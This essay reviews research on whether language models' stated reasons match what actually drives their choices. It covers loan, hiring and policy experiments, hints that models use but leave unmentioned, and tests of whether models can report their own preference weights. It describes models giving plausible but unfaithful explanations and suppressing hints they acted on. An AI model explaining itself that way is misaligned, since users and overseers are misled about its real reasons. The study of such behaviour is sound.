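Users can challenge a premise that a model states, but doing so is useful only if that premise produced the verdict. Models can write a persuasive justification for almost any verdict, including opposite verdicts on the same facts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. It explained the rejection by saying the applicant had too much debt relative to income, and the approval by saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

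A reader who saw only one application would probably accept the model's explanation. Researchers can detect the problem with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature, ask again and compare the answers. One pair of answers proves little, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Over 2,500 applications, however, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. This small average effect suggests that religion decided few applications, so the stated reasons may often have been the main ones.

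### Measuring the gap between reasons and effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a measure. They change one feature of a question, leave everything else the same, and record how far the model's answers shift:

Effect of a feature = average of D(P′ ‖ P) over the feature's alternative values

P is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, and P′ is the distribution after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers also count how often the model's explanations imply that the feature mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation, across features, between the effects and these rates.

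In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man with a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

The same measure would work for policies. Suppose changing a policy's growth figure has an effect of 0.5, changing its Gini coefficient 0.1, and changing its emissions 0. If the model's explanations cite growth 20% of the time, inequality 30% and emissions 90%, the correlation between effects and citation rates is −0.75. Halving all three citation rates would leave the correlation unchanged, so the measure captures which indicators the explanations emphasise but can miss how much they leave out.

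### Planted hints

Much of this research follows *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes cues such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

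Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, but that working can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the working mentioned planted hints that had influenced the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that acknowledged it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints, though less often in models that think before answering.

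Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint had suggested. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint.

These rates depend heavily on the test and on the method used to classify the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For hints that quoted a professor's opinion, the measured rate was 53.9% with one classifier and 97.3% with another.

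Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it claimed that they had given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). The rate may be low partly because some models switched to that answer by chance. In another condition, Young only moved the target answer to first place, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-answer hint were also accidental, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the rest. The result is still relevant to policy advice, because a user who tells a model that it backed a tax last week gives it the same kind of cue.

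A rough keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and leave out most of the working. Either way, an official who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

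### Inferring the driver from choices

A model should ignore hints, but a policy's safety or effectiveness is a legitimate reason to choose it. An explanation can still mislead by naming a reason that didn't drive the choice. To check the explanation, researchers need to know how much each attribute contributed to the choice. Freedman and Toni estimated this in the experiment where models chose which of two policies would do more for a community.

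The four models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, each run with and without thinking. The researchers created 400 pairs of options to estimate the models' priorities and 100 to test the estimates. They presented the same pairs as policies, drugs and software, changing only the goal and the names of the attributes. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and options, and each model answered every version three times. The model had to reply with the letter of its choice and the most important attribute, for example "A. Safety."

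For each model, setting and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A. The researchers coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and d is A's level minus B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. Each coefficient β measures how strongly a one-step difference on that attribute moves the choice, and β₀ captures any preference for whichever option has the label A. The contribution of attribute i is

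Cᵢ = βᵢdᵢ

and the driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

The following case uses invented coefficients, with β₀ set to zero.

| | Coefficient | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.2 | High | Medium | +1 | +1.2 |
| Compliance | 0.6 | Medium | High | −1 | −0.6 |
| Safety | 0.8 | High | Low | +2 | +1.6 |
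| Ease of implementation | 0.4 | Low | High | −2 | −0.8 |

The contributions sum to 1.4, which gives A an 80% chance of being chosen. Safety contributes most, because the policies differ by two steps on safety and only one on effectiveness. If the model answers "A. Effectiveness", its stated reason matches its highest general priority but not the attribute that contributed most to this choice.

### How often the named attribute matched

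On the 100 test pairs in the policy theme, the attribute the models named as their reason was the one that drove the choice in only 69.7% of cases, although the regression predicted 83.2% of their choices. Across all three themes, the figures were 61.0% and 80.4%.

| | Choices predicted, no thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Named attribute matched driver, no thinking | Named attribute matched driver, thinking |
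|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.7% | 89.0% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.4% | 85.8% | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.7% | 86.8% | 70.3% | 78.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 45.8% |

Thinking raised the match between stated reasons and estimated drivers for three models and lowered it for Ministral. The Ministral comparison is less informative because it is between two separately released versions of the model, one of them built for reasoning. The regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices poorly, so the estimates of what drove them are less reliable.

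The 69.7% figure understates how well the models' stated reasons fit their choices. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the option the regression predicts. When a model picks the other option, the driver is an attribute that counts against that choice, so a sensible reason for the choice can't match it. If no stated reasons matched in those cases, then 84% matched in the cases where the regression predicted the choice correctly. For GPT-5-mini with thinking, the figure would be 96%.

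Matching the driver is also easier than a choice among four attributes suggests, because a sensible reason has to be an attribute on which the chosen policy is better. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, each policy is better on exactly one attribute in 24% of pairs, so either choice has only one sensible reason. When the regression predicted a model's choice, picking at random among the attributes favouring that choice would match the driver at least about 60% of the time. For those choices, Ministral with thinking matched the driver at most 69% of the time and GPT-5-nano without thinking at most 68%, so we may learn little more from their stated reasons than which attributes favoured the chosen policy.

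Near-ties account for some of the mismatches. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the two largest contributions, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest gap. Here the researchers defined the driver by the model's actual choice. The largest gaps probably include many pairs in which only one attribute favoured the chosen option, so some of the drop results from the test's design. The mismatches in the largest-gap quarter are harder to explain, because one attribute clearly contributed most and the model named another.

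Freedman and Toni also checked whether models would name an irrelevant attribute. In two versions of the drug theme, they replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. Models named these in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and the regression identified them as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. This shows that the models were not naming attributes at random, but it is only weak evidence that their reasons are faithful, because a model that invented plausible reasons after choosing would also avoid naming label borders.

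### Removing the driver

The driver is an estimate, and a different regression might have identified a different one. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible versions. The first let a two-step difference count for more or less than twice a one-step difference, and the second also let the effect of one attribute depend on the others. In the policy theme, the first identified the same driver as the original regression in 98% of cases, and the second did so in 96%. All three infer the driver from a model's choices across many pairs, so they could be wrong about a particular pair.

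A removal test examines individual pairs more directly. In the invented case, giving both policies medium safety cuts A's lead by 1.6 and puts it 0.2 behind, so the chance of choosing A falls from 80% to 45%. Giving both medium effectiveness instead leaves A ahead by 0.2, with a 55% chance of being chosen. If the model behaves as the regression predicts, equalising safety will change its choice more often than equalising effectiveness.

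The researchers ran such tests for GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen on policy and Ministral on software, all with the models' thinking turned off. They then looked at the 314 cases in which the attribute the model named was not the one that drove its choice.

| | Choice changed after removing the driver | Choice changed after removing the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted from the description | 59.2% | 36.0% |
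| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the regression and the model disagreed, the regression more often identified the attribute that mattered more. But some choices would have changed even if nothing had been removed. Across the three themes, two answers to the same pair favoured different options about 27% of the time, though the options could also have been presented in a different order. This noise should affect both columns about equally, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it may account for much of the 36.0%.

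Deleting text can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the attribute's importance. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), hiding the word "the" in a headline about TikTok reduced the share of a Llama model's outputs classified as right-leaning from nine in ten to four in ten. Setting both options to medium avoids this problem and gave similar results, which makes the removal tests more credible.

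The table pools the three themes, and only Qwen's results concern policy. In the regression, effectiveness accounted for 40% of Qwen's total weight. Setting effectiveness to medium for both policies changed Qwen's choice in 46% of cases and the attribute it named as its reason in 51%. Qwen's stated reasons therefore responded to the evidence, even if they did not always identify the attribute that drove the choice.

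Freedman and Toni call the overall pattern "superficial belief", meaning that models behave as if they had priorities but can only partly report them. The pattern may not hold for growth, inequality or emissions, which were not among the policy attributes. Asking which policy would do more for a community is almost the same as asking which is more effective, so effectiveness may be an unusually easy reason to name correctly. The labels clearly matter, because the match was only 57.4% for drugs and 55.9% for software with the same underlying pairs. Policy advice also usually gives several reasons, and a paragraph that mentions both safety and effectiveness would at least include the reason that drove the choice in the invented case.

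### Reasons as a guide to the next answer

An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful if it helps the reader anticipate what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model saw one of these models' answers to a question and predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The questions covered health, business and ethics. The researchers calculated

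Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has delivered 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

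Even the best explanations left most prediction errors uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A reader would have taken the principle for a general rule, but the model did not follow it after a change that should have been irrelevant.

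Results beyond this example don't suggest that models mainly hide socially sensitive influences. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, a change in education raised the risk of a highly misleading explanation by about 40%, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found that race and gender affected decisions even when models didn't mention them. The two results are compatible because effects of a few percentage points would rarely cause a wrong prediction.

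Stated reasons may be more accurate about a model's general priorities than about single choices. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 mostly older models recommend one of five hotels and give a reason. A high price lowered a hotel's chance of selection by 30.0 percentage points, and an environmental certificate raised it by 11.6. The rank correlation between the models' stated reasons and the weights revealed by their choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models.

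The models' explanations nevertheless did not mention the hotel's position in the list, although being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average. They also cited the hotel's brand more than its small effect justified. A council that reads many of a model's explanations might therefore learn roughly how it ranks costs and emissions, but not that it favours whichever policy the report lists first.

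### Explanations of political judgements

Changing the supposed author of a political text can greatly change a model's verdict on it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Germani and Spitale, varied the supposed author of texts on social and political topics. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts one result in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no named source to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

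The explanation also changed, and now cited the One-China Principle on the grounds that a Chinese person could be expected to share the Chinese government's position. Unlike the explanations of the loan decisions, it mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, the author's nationality. That makes it more faithful in this respect, even though nationality is a poor reason to reject the statement.

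Comparing a model's reasons with those of experts or officials does not test whether those reasons drove the model's choice. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the official explanatory statements for Romanian legislation. A close match would show that a model's reasons are plausible to a parliament, but the model could still have made its choice for other reasons.

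A user can check a model's stated reason for a policy recommendation with a small counterfactual test. If the model recommends policy B and gives lower emissions as its reason, the user can give both policies the same emissions and ask again several times, varying which policy is listed first. If the model now recommends B less often, emissions influenced its choice.

An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret, because B may have had more support than it needed. Suppose lower emissions contribute 2.0 to B's lead, greater equality contributes 1.5, and slower growth takes away 0.5. In a logistic regression like Freedman and Toni's, the model would choose B 95% of the time. Without the emissions advantage, it would still choose B 73% of the time. A user who asked only once would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that the main reason the model gave hadn't affected its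 choice. It would also help to vary things the explanation doesn't mention, such as the growth figures or the ministry proposing the policy, because the user can't tell from the explanation whether they mattered.

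## Whether models can report their weights as numbers

If a model could state its weights accurately, a council could skip most of this testing. It could ask the model once how much growth, equality and emissions count, then apply the answer to any list of policies. The council would need to know how large each weight is, so it wouldn't be enough for the model to name the attribute that drove a choice, as models often did in Freedman and Toni's study.

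A model can also get the numbers right by guessing. Suppose it reports weights of 50 on growth, 30 on equality and 20 on emissions, and its choices imply similar weights. The model may have some access to its own weights. Or it may have reported the priorities of a typical economist and also chosen between policies as a typical economist would, in which case someone who had never seen the model's choices could have guessed its weights just as well.

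### Random weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by training models to use weights that nobody could guess. They adapted a method from *Tell Me About Yourself*, an earlier study in which models trained on risk-seeking or risk-averse choices could describe that tendency in words.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. For each attribute, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total, as in the additive model. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices, 50 per character,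 without stating the weights in the training examples.

Training might not instil exactly the intended weights, so the researchers also measured what the models had learned. Each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers estimated the learned weights with a logistic regression on the differences between the options. They then asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, ten times per character, and averaged the answers. Each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices.

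| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's reports and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and native weights in new settings | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

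The second row shows results for the original models, which answered the same questions without having seen the characters' choices. Their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so guessing from common sense cannot explain the trained models' correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. These correlations are still modest. Even at 0.54, the reports account for only 29% of the variation in the learned weights. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the measurement, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

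### Training models to report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the same models on accurate reports for 50 characters, one report each, and tested them on the other 50 characters. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to about 0.75, although the models had not been trained on correct reports for the characters in the test.

The last two rows of the table cover native weights, which the models already used without any training on a character's choices. The models made 100 decisions for each of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Training on reports helped here too, which suggests that it did more than bring out facts stored during the earlier training.

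This last result is closest to what a council would want, but it is also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. A model has to use common sense to decide which cereal Valjean would like, and it can use the same common sense to report his priorities, so the random weights no longer rule out that explanation.

Training on reports may also have taught the models how to use the scale. The question was how "heavily" they weighted each attribute, so a model with a large negative weight on noise could reasonably answer 80 when the researchers' scoring requires −80. Examples with negative numbers would correct that misunderstanding and raise the correlation, even if the model's knowledge of its weights had not improved.

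### How people compare

Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people at about 0.80, close to that of the trained models. The figure comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

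The human and model figures are calculated differently. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the characters. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could get a correlation near 1 by naming it. When Morris and colleagues pooled their data in a regression, the standardised coefficients, which are roughly comparable to correlations, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. By that measure, the trained models did about as well as people did in the best of the three studies. The models also had less information, because people could remember the choices they had just made.

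Memory does not fully explain people's accuracy. Morris and colleagues paid observers to infer each person's weights from that person's choices. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than people's own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their weights that observers can't work out from the choices.

### Two routes to an accurate report

Even when a model reports random weights correctly, the report may not depend on the weights it uses. Training a model on Macbeth's choices could make it choose high ceilings and, separately, store the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this "causal bypassing", which occurs when an intervention changes the report without acting through the state being reported.

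If a developer's update makes a model give more weight to emissions, a report that depends on the weights in use will change too, but a stored description could stay the same and become wrong.

In their summary of the experiment, also called *Self-interpretability* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell the two routes apart. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature, but agree that the models could be retrieving a stored fact about themselves. They add that the experiment tests stable tendencies, not the computation behind any single answer. This limitation matters less for policy advice, where a user mainly wants to know those tendencies.

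### Looking inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of the reports in the models' internal workings. They trained open models on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. Their main measure is

Faithfulness = corr(weights estimated from choices, reported weights)

calculated over each character's five attributes and averaged across characters. Despite its name, this measures only whether the reports are accurate. The researchers use the word "grounding" for the further requirement that a report arise from the process it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that meet both.

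A model can apply a set of weights reliably and still misreport them. When Qwen3-32B was trained, its choices became accurate much earlier than its reports. At one point, the weights estimated from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later in the same run, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports stayed poor, and the 4B and 8B models ended with negative faithfulness.

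These results are for models answering without reasoning. In a single run with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B did not show the same early collapse in faithfulness, so the gap may be smaller for models that reason before they report their weights.

The researchers then compared the early and late versions of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and training had added a small set of parameters to each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. When the researchers removed these additions layer by layer, the late version's choices and reports were affected five or six layers earlier than the early version's. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the model's existing mechanisms to put it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B reported its weights badly when the researchers trained all 40 layers,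 but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

To test for grounding, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the late version and reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same components mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task also restored much more of the model's behaviour on the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

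In the accurate models, choices and reports partly rely on the same components, which is evidence against a purely separate stored description. This overlap doesn't show that a model observes its own decisions, because both tasks could draw on a shared record of Macbeth's tastes without either one monitoring the other. For a user, that might be good enough, since a change to the shared record should alter both the choices and the report.

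The accurate and inaccurate reporters in this comparison started from versions with different amounts of training, which could account for some of the difference in similarity. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early version alone, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38). The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't certify a particular model. The researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by an unrelated route.

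Training models to report their weights could encourage reports that match the weights without depending on them. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals, such as the activity of one artificial neuron. The reports closely matched the signals' natural values. But when the researchers replaced a signal with a different value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for signals in late layers. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this, but only for the neurons and layers used in training. A neuron's activity is far simpler than a weight on equality, but the result shows that a high correlation after training on reports does not establish that the reports depend on the signal.

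### What a correlation leaves out

Even a grounded report with a perfect correlation could mislead a council about which policy the model prefers. Suppose a model compares policies A and B again, with emissions as the environmental indicator, and its choices imply weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When asked to rate the importance of each indicator out of 100, it answers 80, 60 and 60, which rescale to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

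| | Growth | Equality | Emissions | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | A |
| Reported weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.55 | B |

The correlation between the two sets of weights is exactly 1, because each reported weight equals 0.25 plus a quarter of the revealed one. Adding a constant to all the weights leaves the correlation unchanged but can change which policy scores higher. Here the constant makes the model look more even-handed than it is. For other policies, if the differences between them on the three indicators are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the two sets of weights give opposite rankings for 12% of pairs, or 16% of those in which neither policy dominates.

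A low correlation can be just as misleading. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 have a correlation of −0.5 with weights of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, although the two sets would almost always lead to the same choice of policy. High correlations also arise easily by chance when there are few indicators. If reported and revealed weights were unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation would exceed 0.8 about 20% of the time with three indicators and 5% of the time with five.

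The results of Plunkett and colleagues have a related limitation, because half of their random weights were negative. If a model always answered 50 or −50, matching only the sign of each target weight, its answers would have a correlation of 0.87 with the targets. Since the learned weights differ somewhat from the targets, the correlation with the learned weights would be roughly 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The models' actual correlations after training on reports were 0.74 and 0.75. Their answers may well have reflected more than the signs, but these correlations cannot show that. Almost everyone wants more growth and lower emissions, so the signs are rarely in doubt in policy evaluation, and a useful report has to get the sizes right.

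Morris and colleagues also calculated the average absolute gap between reported and estimated weights, which was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. This measure would detect the error in the example. A more direct measure for policy would be the share of new policy pairs for which the reported and estimated weights produce different rankings.

### Applying the method to policy indicators

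No published study appears to have trained a model to use random weights for policy indicators and then asked it to report them. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between goods and services, and they do not know how far training models to report their weights would generalise. In their later summary, they report similar results when models chose for themselves instead of for a character. This is somewhat encouraging, because a model giving policy advice usually has no character to play.

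Researchers could adapt the method by inventing ministries instead of characters. They would give each ministry random weights on growth, equality, emissions and trust between people. The weights would all be positive, so a model would get no credit for knowing their signs. The model would learn from each ministry's choices between policies and then make new choices, from which the researchers would estimate the weights it had learned.

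The question about weights would have to state the range of each indicator. Plunkett and colleagues calculated weights relative to each attribute's full range, but their prompt showed only two options, so the model had to recall or estimate it. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking for a rate of exchange, such as how many Gini points would offset one percentage point of growth. A council could also use that number most easily.

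Testing a model with random weights would show whether it can report what it has learned, but a council needs to know the model's default weights. To test whether models report these accurately, researchers could ask several models to guess one another's weights, much as Morris and colleagues used observers. If Claude predicts GPT's weight on emissions as well as GPT does, GPT's report contains nothing beyond common knowledge. They should also ask about each kind of policy separately. GPT-4o mini gave inflation much more weight in an interest-rate decision than in a stimulus, so one set of numbers could not have described both.
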